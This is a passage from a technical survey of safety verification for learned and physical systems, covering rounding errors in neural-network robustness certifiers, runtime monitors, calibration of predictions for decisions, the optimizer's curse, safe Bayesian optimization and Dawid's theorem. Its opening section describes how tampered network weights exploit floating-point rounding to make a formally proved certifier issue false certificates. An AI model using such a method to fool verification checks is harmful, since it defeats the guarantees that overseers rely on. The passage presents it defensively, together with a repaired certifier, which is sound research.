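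Murray first tested whether rounding could make an existing certifier of this kind issue false certificates. The certifier does its own calculations in exact arithmetic and has been formally proved correct. Its value for L is deliberately too high, which might have compensated for the rounding errors. A search found pairs of images that the certifier got wrong, but the images in each pair were less than about two millionths of a unit apart, whereas such tests usually use distances between 0.1 and 0.3. At the usual distances, Murray found no false certificate for an ordinary test image on any of three normally trained networks.

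The result changed when Murray tampered with the weights of a digit-reading network, adding a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer. The two changes practically cancel in exact arithmetic, but in single precision they leave rounding errors about a million times larger than before. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the running network labelled differently. The certifier could not distinguish the tampered network from the original because its proofs assumed exact arithmetic, in which the two are nearly the same.

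A larger L would not fix this. Rounding can shift a network's output by a fixed amount however close two images are, so no constant limits the change per unit of distance. Murray therefore keeps L for the theoretical network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the margin. The certifier approves an image only if

observed margin − L × r − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where E₁ bounds the rounding error for the image itself and E₂ bounds it for every image within distance r. The argument goes from the running network's margin at the original image to the exact margin there, at a cost of E₁. It then moves to the nearby image in exact arithmetic, at a cost of L × r, and returns to the running network at a cost of E₂. Suppose the observed margin is 5 and L × r is 4. The old check passes the image. The new one passes it if E₁ and E₂ are 0.3 each, and rejects it if they are 0.6 each. A further check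 rules out numbers too large for the format.

The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. Its extra caution only slightly reduced the share of test images it certified on the digit network, from 95.74% to 95.50%. On a network for small colour photographs, the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%. Measuring that network's behaviour in double precision before deployment, and using the measurements to tighten the error bounds, raised the share to 32.95%.

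Even this repair has a transfer condition. A proof assistant has checked Murray's theory, but the certifier itself is a separate Python program without a proof. The machine-checked theorems also assume particular rounding rules. Murray ran the networks with purpose-written code because TensorFlow, a widely used library, replaces extremely small single-precision numbers with zero, which those rules don't permit. (Murray extends the theory to that case, though without a machine-checked proof.)

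Rounding currently looks like a small risk for normally trained networks, but it is a serious one for networks from an untrusted supplier. Neither finding shows whether the labels are correct, since a network can robustly mislabel a glass wall as "open floor" in every number format and order of addition.

### Checking the model while the system runs

A robot can also compare its model with what happens while it runs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts from the view that every model of a physical system deviates from the real one. Its method uses a verified model to derive monitors, which are small programs that check during operation whether the system still behaves as the model allows.

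The link between monitor and proof is easiest to see when the proof works step by step. Such a proof uses an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout, such as "the car can still stop before the obstacle". It establishes three facts:

- Every state that satisfies the invariant is safe.
- The starting state satisfies the invariant.
- Any step that the model allows, from a state that satisfies the invariant, leads to another such state.

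The monitor checks whether the model allows the step between two successive observations. If it does, the proof covers that step, so an invariant that held before the step still holds after it. The engineer then has to assume only that the observations are accurate and the starting condition is true, rather than that the system will always fit the model.

Suppose that in the model of a car, braking reduces its speed by 5 metres per second every second. The car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 12 metres from an obstacle. According to the model, it needs 10 metres to stop, so the invariant holds and the car begins to brake. One second later it should have covered 7.5 metres and slowed to 5 metres per second. But the road is wet, and the car has covered 9 metres and slowed only to 8 metres per second. That step is impossible in the model, so the monitor raises an alarm.

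The alarm is correct but too late, since the car has 3 metres left and now needs 16 to stop. Even with a check every tenth of a second, the car would have about 11 metres left at the first alarm and need 24. A failed check shows that the proof no longer applies, but a fallback can keep the car safe only if some safe action is still available.

Checking commands before the car carries them out avoids part of this problem. Platzer's lecture slides, *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, treat these controller monitors separately from model monitors. If an unverified controller tries to accelerate when the model requires braking, the system can reject the command and brake. This prevents decisions that are bad according to the model, but it can still fail on wet roads, where the car may brake less effectively than the model assumes.

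Monitors are also limited to what they measure. As the warehouse robot approaches the glass, its position and speed follow the equations of motion. A monitor that checks only whether the robot follows those equations would pass every step until the impact.

Later work from the same group deals with monitoring and arithmetic together. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) generate an executable controller from a verified model and use several theorem provers to verify the steps between them. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a summary of the project, mentions machine-checked proofs about interval arithmetic and a verified program for checking the safety proof. Whether the physical environment matches the model remains open, and verified monitors check this at run time. Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on commodity robot hardware. The group later rebuilt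 the method on a logic of games between a controller and its environment, to make the running system more robust and to support more kinds of model.

### Estimating whether the assumptions hold

A yes-or-no monitor needs observations that show whether an assumption holds, but measurements are often too noisy to be conclusive. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) estimate probabilities instead. They first verify a system under explicit assumptions, for instance that it starts in a certain region and that its motion follows certain equations. They then build a monitor for each assumption, which outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that the assumption holds, and combine these confidences into one estimate of the probability that the safety proof applies.

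The usefulness of such an estimate depends on its calibration, which they measure in three ways. Let M be the monitor's output and A the event that the assumption holds.

Expected calibration error = the average of |Pr(A | M) − M|

Maximum calibration error = the maximum over p of |Pr(A | M = p) − p|

Conservative calibration error = the maximum over p of [p − Pr(A | M = p)]

The expected error is the average gap between the monitor's output and the probability that the assumption holds given that output. The maximum error is the largest such gap. Both include overconfidence and underconfidence, while the conservative error is the worst case of overconfidence alone. Suppose a monitor outputs 0.9 half the time, when the assumption holds in 80% of cases, and 0.3 the other half, when it holds in 50%. The expected error is the average of 0.1 and 0.2, or 0.15. The maximum error is 0.2, and the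 conservative error is 0.1, because only the output of 0.9 is too high. A monitor with a conservative error of zero or less never overstates the probability that the assumption holds.

### From confidence in the assumptions to confidence in safety

What people want to know is whether the system will be safe, not whether some assumptions hold. Ruchkin and colleagues connect the two with three quantities:

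- e₁ is an upper limit on how often the real system is safe when it behaves in a way its model doesn't include.
- e₂ is an upper limit on how often the model is safe when the verification assumptions fail.
- e₃ is the expected calibration error of the combined confidence, as an estimate that the assumptions hold.

The expected error of the combined confidence, taken as a prediction of safety, is provably at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. The monitor predicts trouble whenever the assumptions fail, so if the system stays safe anyway, the prediction underestimated its safety, and that counts as an error.

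The bound on overconfidence requires only that the assumptions be sufficient, meaning that verification succeeded under them. The conservative error for safety is then no greater than the conservative error for the assumptions. This is because the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so the probability of safety is at least the probability that they hold. A confidence that doesn't overstate the smaller probability can't overstate the larger one. The assumptions don't have to be necessary for safety, and the model doesn't have to explain most safe behaviour. Assumptions that are stricter than necessary cause false alarms but don't make the confidence too high.

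Both results take the error of the combined confidence as given. To bound that error from the errors of the separate monitors, Ruchkin and colleagues consider two assumptions that must both hold, and multiply the two confidences. They assume that each monitor has a known maximum calibration error, and also the following:

- Given the combined confidence, whether one assumption holds is independent of whether the other does.
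- Given its own monitor's output, whether an assumption holds is independent of the combined confidence. The other monitor, in other words, adds no information about it.
- Knowing the combined confidence does not increase the variance of either monitor's output. (Only the bound on expected error needs this.)

If the monitors' maximum errors are m₁ and m₂, the expected error of the product M₁M₂ is at most the larger of 4m₁m₂ and √(Var M₁ × Var M₂) + m₁ + m₂ + m₁m₂. This bound is tight only when the monitors are well calibrated and their outputs vary little. The bound on conservative error is looser still, at 0.25 even if both monitors are perfectly calibrated. When the product is x, each confidence is at least x, so each assumption holds with probability at least x, and both hold with probability at least x². The gap between x and x² is largest at x = ½, where it is 0.25.

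The independence assumptions affect how far the guarantee can be trusted. If two assumptions each hold 90% of the time and are independent, the chance that both hold is 81%. If one cause, such as heavy rain, always breaks them together, the true chance is 90%, so 81% is a cautious estimate. If they never fail at the same time, the true chance is 80%, so 81% is slightly too high. For redundant sensors, where one working sensor is enough, a shared cause is the dangerous case. If two sensors each work 90% of the time, independence gives a 99% chance that at least one works, but if rain always blinds both together, the true chance is 90%.

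### A mountain car and an underwater vehicle

Ruchkin and colleagues tried the method on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. The first is a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A run counts as safe if the car reaches the top within 110 steps. One monitor estimates whether the starting position and sensor noise lie in the region where verification succeeded. Some runs use a steeper hill, so the other monitor estimates whether the car is moving as the verified model predicts.

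The second system is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. Again, one monitor tracks whether the vehicle is in the verified region, and the other tracks whether it moves as expected. In a third of runs, a fin may jam and limit how sharply the vehicle can turn.

The table gives the expected calibration error of each confidence as a prediction of safety (lower is better). It also gives a ranking score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen safe case receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

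| Source of confidence | Car: error | Car: ranking | Vehicle: error | Vehicle: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the verified region | 0.285 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.796 |
| Monitor of the motion | 0.241 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.659 |
| Product of the two | 0.129 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.821 |
| Logistic regression on the two | 0.129 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.829 |

For the car, multiplying the confidences roughly halves the error. For the underwater vehicle, the product beats the better of the two monitors by only 0.004, far less than the variation between repeated trials. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, did best on the underwater vehicle, but engineers can fit it only if they have recorded both monitors and the assumptions together. The product lets different teams build and calibrate their monitors separately.

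The results also show how e₁ and e₂ matter in practice. When the assumptions failed, the car still succeeded in 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6%. Because these rates were low, confidence in the assumptions could stand in for confidence in safety.

Neither product was conservative. In the worst of ten confidence ranges, each overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points on average. Ruchkin and colleagues then recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the overconfidence but raised the expected error from 0.107 to 0.31, as the product became much too pessimistic. For the car, the expected error rose from 0.129 to 0.223 and the worst overconfidence hardly changed. The motion monitor had become more cautious on average but less cautious in its most confident predictions, which an operator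 would be most inclined to trust.

All these figures come from simulators. The researchers calibrated the monitors on half of the runs and tested them on the other half, so the test runs had the same mix of hills, noise and jammed fins as the calibration runs. If fins jammed far more often at sea than in the simulator, a confidence of 0.9 could stop corresponding to a 90% probability, and the monitor's output would not reveal the mismatch. As a longer-term goal, Ruchkin and colleagues suggest monitoring the assumptions behind the monitors. Those new monitors would also need calibrating on data that resemble the conditions at sea.

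## Which kind of calibration makes predicted outcomes match real ones?

A calibrated monitor estimates how likely an assumption is to hold. An agent that picks actions by their predicted consequences also needs its expected losses to match its actual losses. Calibration guarantees this match on average if the agent's choices depend only on the prediction. But most planners also consider other information, such as an action's reward, and their expected and actual losses can then differ greatly even when the predictor passes every calibration test.

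### Why calibrated predictions give accurate expected losses

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of someone who decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day is a loss of 0.1, and not having it on a rainy day is a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9 × p without it, so it is worth carrying when p is at least 10%.

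Suppose the forecast is a 5% chance of rain on half of all days and 40% on the other half. On the 5% days, the person leaves the umbrella at home and expects a loss of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. On the 40% days, they carry it and expect a loss of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The average expected loss is 0.0525. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on 5% of the first group of days and 40% of the second, so the actual average loss is also 0.0525.

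The general argument has the same structure. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let δ(p) be the action the agent takes when the prediction is p, and let ℓ(a, y) be the loss from action a.

1. Take all the cases with the same prediction v. Because the action depends only on the prediction, the agent does the same thing, δ(v), in all of them.
2. The agent's expected loss in each of these cases is v × ℓ(δ(v), 1) + (1 − v) × ℓ(δ(v), 0).
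3. The actual average loss is given by the same formula, with v replaced by the fraction of these cases in which the event happens.
4. Calibration means that this fraction is v. The two losses are therefore equal for every prediction, and so they are equal overall.

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, call this property "no surprises". They pair it with "no regrets", which means that no other way of turning the same predictions into actions would have a lower average loss. This also follows, because the agent takes the action with the lowest expected loss for each prediction, and the expected losses are accurate. Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if taking its predictions at face value is optimal for every possible decision.

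"No regrets" compares the agent only with others that use the same predictions, so it holds even if the forecaster predicts 10% every morning. The argument also treats the outcomes as fixed, so it doesn't cover forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict.

### Decision calibration

Full calibration is hard to check when there are many possible outcomes. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that sells predictions of skin disease to hospitals with different treatments and priorities. If there are 100 diseases, each prediction is a list of 100 probabilities. Full calibration requires that, among the patients who receive any given list, the diseases occur in exactly those proportions. The number of possible lists can grow exponentially with the number of diseases, and so can the amount of data needed to check them.

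A common shortcut is to check calibration only for the most likely disease. Suppose a predictor gives a group of patients a 60% chance of eczema, 30% of psoriasis and 10% of melanoma, but the true proportions are 60%, 10% and 30%. The predictor passes the check because it is right about eczema, but a doctor deciding whether to order biopsies will find three times as much melanoma as predicted. Zhao and colleagues prove that this shortcut guarantees accurate expected losses for only one narrow kind of decision, in which the user either names a disease or takes a fixed loss for answering "I don't know".

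Their alternative, decision calibration, asks for the equality of losses directly, but only for a chosen set of losses and decision rules. For every loss ℓ and rule δ in the set,

average of ℓ(δ(p), Ŷ) = average of ℓ(δ(p), Y),

where Y is the real outcome and Ŷ is an imaginary one drawn from the predicted probabilities. A hospital can calculate the left side before it knows any outcomes. If its loss is in the set, it can rely on that figure, and it would do no better by using another rule from the set.

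Zhao and colleagues give an algorithm that adjusts an existing predictor until it is decision calibrated. When users choose among a limited number of actions, the data it needs grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes. On photographs of skin lesions and everyday objects, the algorithm led to better decisions and more accurate estimates of loss than existing recalibration methods.

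In *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to risk-averse people, such as investors who weigh extreme losses more heavily. They describe each loss by m features of the outcome. If the agent always takes the action that looks best, the number of samples needed even to check decision calibration grows at least as fast as √m, and some kinds of loss need infinitely many features. This obstacle disappears if the agent randomises a little, favouring better-looking actions without always choosing the best-looking one, because a tiny change in the prediction then no longer makes it switch entirely from one action to another.

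### How much miscalibration costs

Real predictors are never perfectly calibrated, so it matters how much payoff users can lose by trusting them. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure this with the calibration decision loss (CDL). For a given task, they compare the average payoff of an agent that trusts the predictions with the average payoff it would get if it first corrected each prediction to the observed frequency. The CDL is the largest gain from this correction over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1.

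In one example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days, when it rains on 20% of them, and a 60% chance on the other half, when it rains on 80%. The expected calibration error is 0.2. But someone who carries an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing by using these forecasts, because correcting them to 20% and 80% would lead to the same choices.

Someone with a different threshold does lose from miscalibration. Suppose the loss is 0.3 for carrying the umbrella on a dry day and 0.7 for not having it in the rain, which makes the threshold 30%. This person carries it on days with a 40% forecast, for an average loss of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Leaving it at home on those days would have meant an average loss of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Half of all days have this forecast, so miscalibration adds an average loss of 0.05 per day.

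Writing ECE for the expected calibration error, the two measures are related by

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The CDL can be close to the lower limit. If every forecast is off by 0.05 in the same direction and the forecasts are spread evenly, the CDL is about 0.05² = 0.0025. Correcting the forecasts rarely changes the agent's action, because the agent's threshold must lie between the forecast and the true probability. When the action does change, the two actions are almost equally good.

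However, the CDL measures regret, not the difference between the payoff an agent expects and the one it gets. In the reverse of the example, the forecaster says 20% and 80% when the true frequencies are 40% and 60%. The person with the 50% threshold again has no regrets, but expects to choose correctly on 80% of days and does so on only 60%. With payoffs between 0 and 1, an agent can misjudge its average payoff by as much as the ECE, which may be as large as √CDL. A CDL of 0.0025 therefore allows an error of 0.05, which is serious if the agent is supposed to cause harm in no more than 1% of its actions.

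The CDL is also impossible to test directly. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers a perfectly calibrated predictor whose forecasts are spread between one third and two thirds. In any finite sample, almost every forecast occurs only once, so one could "correct" each to 0 or 1 after seeing the outcome. The CDL measured on the sample is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample, although the true CDL is zero.

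There are two ways to avoid this problem. Gopalan and colleagues restrict the corrections, for example to those that never reverse the order of two forecasts, and show that the resulting measure can be estimated efficiently. Bairaktari and colleagues object that this ignores some kinds of miscalibration. They propose instead changing how people use the forecasts, roughly by having them round each forecast before acting on it, so that many cases share the same number. Their measure then bounds the regret of anyone who does this, whatever the task. This seems the better option for an engineer who controls how the agent uses its predictions.

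### When the planner looks at more than the prediction

Suppose a planner has 10,000 candidate actions. The 1,000 with the highest reward each have a 20% chance of causing harm, and the other 9,000 never cause harm. A predictor gives every action a 2% chance of harm. It is perfectly calibrated over the candidates, because carrying them all out would cause harm in about 200 cases. But the planner carries out only the 100 actions with the highest reward, which cause about 20 cases of harm instead of the predicted two.

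The derivation assumes that the action depends only on the prediction, and that assumption fails here. Every candidate has the same prediction, so a planner that used only the prediction would have to treat them all alike or pick at random, and 2% of the actions it carried out would cause harm. This planner also considers pay, which carries information about harm that the prediction leaves out. It therefore treats cases with the same prediction differently, so step 1 of the derivation no longer holds.

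Calibration ensures that harm occurs in 2% of all the cases where the predicted risk is 2%. The planner needs the same to be true of the subset of those cases in which it chooses the action, but there harm occurs in 20%. Zhao and colleagues explicitly exclude this situation by allowing their decision rules to use the details of a case only through the prediction.

One remedy is multicalibration, which requires the predictor to be calibrated within each of a collection of groups as well as overall. If the tenth of actions with the highest payoff is one of the groups, the predictor has to give those actions an average risk of 20%. Gopalan and Hu motivate the idea with a disease predictor that is accurate for patients in general but not for a small group with a particular medical history. But someone has to choose the groups, and a group can contain a smaller one with a much higher risk. If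 all the harm comes from the top 1% of actions, a check on the top 10% averages them with nine times as many harmless ones.

Tang and colleagues' definition allows decision rules to depend on any recorded feature, so a developer could include the planner's own rule in the set. The equality would then hold for that rule, but not necessarily for the planner after an upgrade that lets it search more candidates or weigh pay differently.

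### The optimizer's curse

Selection can also make predictions too high when the planner looks only at its own estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, study an agent that estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Suppose there are three options, all with a true value of 0, and each estimate is unbiased, with an independent, normally distributed error (mean 0, standard deviation 1). On average, the highest estimate is about 0.85, so the agent expects that much but gets 0.

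The same thing happens in general. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is truly best. The estimate for the best option is right on average, and no option is worth more than the best one, so the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The effect grows with the number of options. If all the true values are 0, the highest of 10 estimates averages 1.54 and the highest of 100 averages 2.51. An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated harm underestimates harm in the same way.

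The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction gives 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, compared with 0.22 in the original article. At two standard deviations it gives 0.21, so an agent that picks the best option 92% of the time still expects too much on average.

Unbiased estimates and calibrated ones are easy to confuse. An estimate is unbiased if, for any given true value, the estimates average to that value. It is calibrated if, for any given estimate, the true values average to that estimate. An agent knows its estimates and not the true values, so it needs calibration. Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian: start with a prior distribution for the true values, update it on the estimates, and rank the options by the averages of the resulting posteriors.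 If the true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and the errors have variance s², then

corrected estimate = m + τ² / (τ² + s²) × (estimate − m).

This pulls every estimate towards the mean, and it pulls harder when the errors are large. Suppose that m is 0, both variances are 1, and there are three options. The highest raw estimate averages about 1.2. The corrected estimate for that option averages about 0.6, which is also the option's average true value, so the correction removes the disappointment.

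The correction works only if the prior is right. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) states this condition as knowing the distribution of the true values. If all three options are worth 0 but the agent uses the same prior as before, it halves its estimates and still expects about 0.42. An agent can try to learn the spread of true values from the estimates, though three options give it little to learn from. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this kind of hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a similar article a year later.

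Correcting each option's estimate separately may not be enough either. Suppose the three options share a single true value, drawn from the prior, and only the errors differ. Halving each raw estimate then makes it calibrated when taken alone, but the highest of the three corrected estimates averages 0.42, while the true value averages 0. The agent's choice depends on all three estimates, so each corrected estimate has to be calibrated given all of them. As in the example of the best-paying actions, the choice used information that the prediction had not taken into account.

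### New circumstances and rare disasters

Predicted and actual losses are equal on average over a particular mix of circumstances. Suppose a forecast of a 20% chance of rain is given on four dry-season days for every wet-season day, and it rains on 10% of those dry-season days and 60% of those wet-season days. The forecast is calibrated, since 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. In a year when the wet season lasts longer and the forecast is given equally often in each season, it rains on 35% of the days with this forecast. Calibrating separately for each season would fix this, but would not correct for a change in the weather within a season.

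Even if nothing changes, frequencies from a limited sample are uncertain. Simeone points out that an agent that estimates a fixed action's payoff by its observed average will be too optimistic about half the time. Simeone recommends planning for the worst probability within some distance of the observed frequency, and gives a formula for the distance. For an event that either happens or doesn't, 1,000 observations give 95% confidence that the true probability is within about 4.7 percentage points of the observed frequency. An agent that has seen harm in 2% of cases should therefore plan for up to 6.7%. A wider margin can also cover a change of circumstances, but someone has to decide how large a change to allow for, and data from the old circumstances can't determine that.

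An average is also a poor measure of the risk from one rare, severe event. Suppose each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an accident with a loss of 10 million, and a predictor puts the chance at zero. Its calibration error is only 0.00001, but the agent underestimates its expected loss by 100 per action. Testing would probably not reveal the error, because 10,000 trials have a 90% chance of passing without an accident. A small CDL does not rule out such a loss, because it applies to payoffs between 0 and 1 and, as Hu and Wu note, the loss from miscalibration grows in proportion to the stakes.

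A limit on how often failures happen also doesn't account for how severe they are. An agent that fails in 1% of cases meets a 1% limit whether each failure dents a shelf or kills someone. Simeone suggests using the average outcome over the worst 1% of cases, known as conditional value-at-risk. This accounts for severity, but it depends on the probabilities of extreme cases, for which there is usually the least data.

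### Safe learning for control

Engineers who tune controllers on real machines face all these problems at once. They want the best setting, but trying a bad one could wreck the machine. The SafeOpt algorithm, introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), searches for the best setting while trying only those it can show to be safe. Researchers have applied SafeOpt and its variants to robots and to electrical stimulation of the spinal cord and the brain.

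A setting x is safe if the machine's unknown performance there, f(x), is at least a threshold h. SafeOpt starts from a few settings that engineers already know are safe. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted value μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting, and uses μ(x) − βσ(x) as a lower bound on f(x). It also assumes a known limit L on how much performance can change per unit of distance between settings. If h is 0, L is 2 and the lower bound at one setting is 0.6, every setting within a distance of 0.3 from it is safe. SafeOpt then considers the safe settings that might be the best or might reveal new safe ones, tries the one whose performance is most uncertain, updates the model and repeats.

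The safety proof assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for every setting x and at every step.

This condition means that the true function stays within β standard deviations of the prediction at every setting and throughout the search. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning call a model that meets it "well calibrated", though it is much stronger than requiring predicted frequencies to match observed ones. Because the bound holds for all settings at once, it holds however the algorithm chooses among them, so the optimizer's curse does no damage. A band that contained the true function at only 95% of settings would not be enough, because the search might favour the other 5%.

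One valid choice of β is

β = B + (R / √λ) × √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

Here R describes the size of the measurement noise, and λ is the model's assumed noise variance (below 1 in this version of the formula). I is the identity matrix, and K is a matrix of similarities between the settings tried so far. These are all known or fairly easy to judge, but B is harder. It is an upper bound on the norm of f, which measures roughly how large and jagged f is relative to the model's assumptions. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), by Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, proves that a version of SafeOpt for several safety constraints is safe with high probability. The theorem holds even if an adversary chooses f, provided that its norm is at most B.

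### The guessed number

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they know of replaces the calculated β with a rule of thumb, usually 2, 3 or 4. The safety proof then no longer applies. To see what happens in practice, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function whose norm they knew and counted the runs that tried at least one unsafe setting.

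| How the researchers set β | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with the true norm | 0 |
| Formula with too low a norm (2.5) | 1,338 |

With δ = 0.01, the formula allows about 100 unsafe runs. The algorithm had far fewer when it used the true norm. When the norm was too low, it had 13 times as many as allowed, even though it used the correct formula.

These results come from one function, and the size of the problem varies widely. In a separate test on 100 functions, the true function went outside the two-standard-deviation band in 27% of data sets on average, but the standard deviation across results was larger than that average. A rule of thumb can work well, and Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge others' reported successes. But engineers use SafeOpt when no unsafe trial is acceptable, so they can't find a good β by trial and error.

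The researchers' main objection is that nobody knows how to derive B from ordinary engineering knowledge. An engineer may know how quickly a motor's performance can change with a setting, but not the norm of the function that describes this relationship. Choosing a very large B instead can make the band so wide that the algorithm can't identify any new setting as safe, and it's also unclear what counts as large.

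Their repair, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), takes the statistical model out of the safety check. It assumes only the limit L on how fast performance changes and a limit E on the measurement error. After measuring a value y at setting x, it accepts a new setting x′ if

y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

The true performance at x is at least y − E, and performance at x′ can be lower than at x by at most L times the distance between them, so x′ is safe. With a threshold of 0, a measurement of 1, an error of at most 0.2 and L = 2, every setting within 0.4 of x is safe. This guarantee holds with certainty for any β. The Gaussian process only helps to decide which safe setting to try next, so a bad model can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best setting it can safely reach, but it performed well in the researchers' experiments.

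LoSBO's guarantee also transfers to the real system only if L and E are correct. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physics or detailed simulations, and say that practitioners must judge the assumptions case by case. An engineer can understand and dispute a claim such as "performance changes by at most 2 per unit", so for most machines LoSBO's assumption is easier to defend than a guess at B.

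Other researchers have kept the norm and tried to estimate it. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from data as the search proceeds, separately for different regions, so the algorithm can explore less cautiously where the function is smooth. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) add statistical guarantees for the estimate and prove that the resulting algorithm is safe. They tested it on physics simulators and a real inverted pendulum, a standard balancing task.

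This replaces the guess with a calculation, but the calculation requires an assumption about untested settings. A finite set of measurements can give a lower bound on a function's norm, but the measurements can't by themselves rule out a sharp drop in performance between two measured settings. Such a drop would make the norm much larger and could damage the machine.

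## Is a Bayesian agent's confidence in its own forecasts evidence that they are right?

A Bayesian agent's confidence in its own forecasts is not evidence that they are right. Every Bayesian agent that learns the outcomes is certain that its forecasts will prove calibrated in the long run, including agents whose forecasts are badly wrong. Someone therefore still has to supply the assumptions that accurate expected losses depend on, such as the right groups for multicalibration or a limit on how fast a machine's performance can change.

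### Dawid's theorem

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) imagines a weather forecaster who announces the probability of rain for the next day, learns whether it rained, and repeats this forever. The forecaster is coherent, meaning here that every forecast comes from a single prior Π, updated on everything that has happened so far. Π assigns a probability to every event defined on the infinite sequence of wet and dry days.

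A critic tests the forecasts on a chosen set of days. The critic can use anything known the day before to decide whether to include a day, even the forecast itself, but not that day's weather. Even-numbered days would do, as would days that follow a wet day or days with a forecast close to 30%. Let p_k be the fraction of the chosen days up to day k on which it rained, and π_k the average forecast for those days. Dawid proves:

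With Π-probability one, if the critic chooses infinitely many days, then p_k − π_k → 0.

The proof treats the forecaster's errors as winnings in a series of fair bets. The error is 1 minus the forecast on a wet day and 0 minus the forecast on a dry day. The expected error is zero under the forecaster's own probabilities, whatever happened before. Dawid divides the error on the nth chosen day by n and adds up the results. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, the variance of this sum stays bounded, and a standard theorem about fair bets implies that the sum converges with probability one. The sum can converge only if the average error tends to zero.

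The bets are fair only according to Π, and the proof uses no information about the real weather. The theorem is therefore a belief-level guarantee. It shows only that the forecaster is certain of being calibrated. In a published comment on Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane gives the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. This person is coherent, so the theorem applies to them too.

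The theorem also depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) point out in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a coherent forecaster who doesn't learn the outcomes expects to be calibrated only under a further condition. This applies to an agent that never finds out whether its actions hurt anyone.

Dawid finds the result disturbing. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that they think tomorrow's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding, and that for years the maximum exceeds it 80% of the time. Most people would start naming higher temperatures. But a coherent forecaster has already used the whole record in making each forecast, and must still give tomorrow's maximum a 50% chance of exceeding the temperature named. Dawid concludes that people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would a statistical package, and replace them when they conflict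 with the record, but admits that replacing them is incoherent and might not improve the forecasts. Kadane is less troubled, because a complete prior would already include a response to every possible record, but doubts that any human could write one down.

### An agent that misses a pattern

Suppose an agent's prior covers only coins of fixed bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. After seeing r ones in n trials, it assigns probability (r + 1)/(n + 2) to the next trial being a one. The agent then watches a sequence that strictly alternates between ones and zeros.

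| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a one | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

By trial 1,000 the forecast is 49.95%. Nearly all the forecasts are close to 50%, and half the outcomes are ones, so the agent passes the usual calibration test. But on even-numbered trials, the average forecast approaches 50% while every outcome is a one. A critic could have chosen the even-numbered trials in advance, so by Dawid's theorem the agent gave probability zero to a permanent gap of this kind.

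More data doesn't help, because in this agent's model the order of the outcomes carries no information. The agent gave the sequence of the first 20 trials a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million, but it gave the same probability to every other sequence with ten ones. It therefore doesn't treat this sequence as unusual, and it forecasts 50% for trial 21. Dawid remarks that the usual test is weak for such an agent, since the agent passes whenever the overall frequency of ones converges. A test on only the trials that follow a one is stronger, and this agent would fail it.

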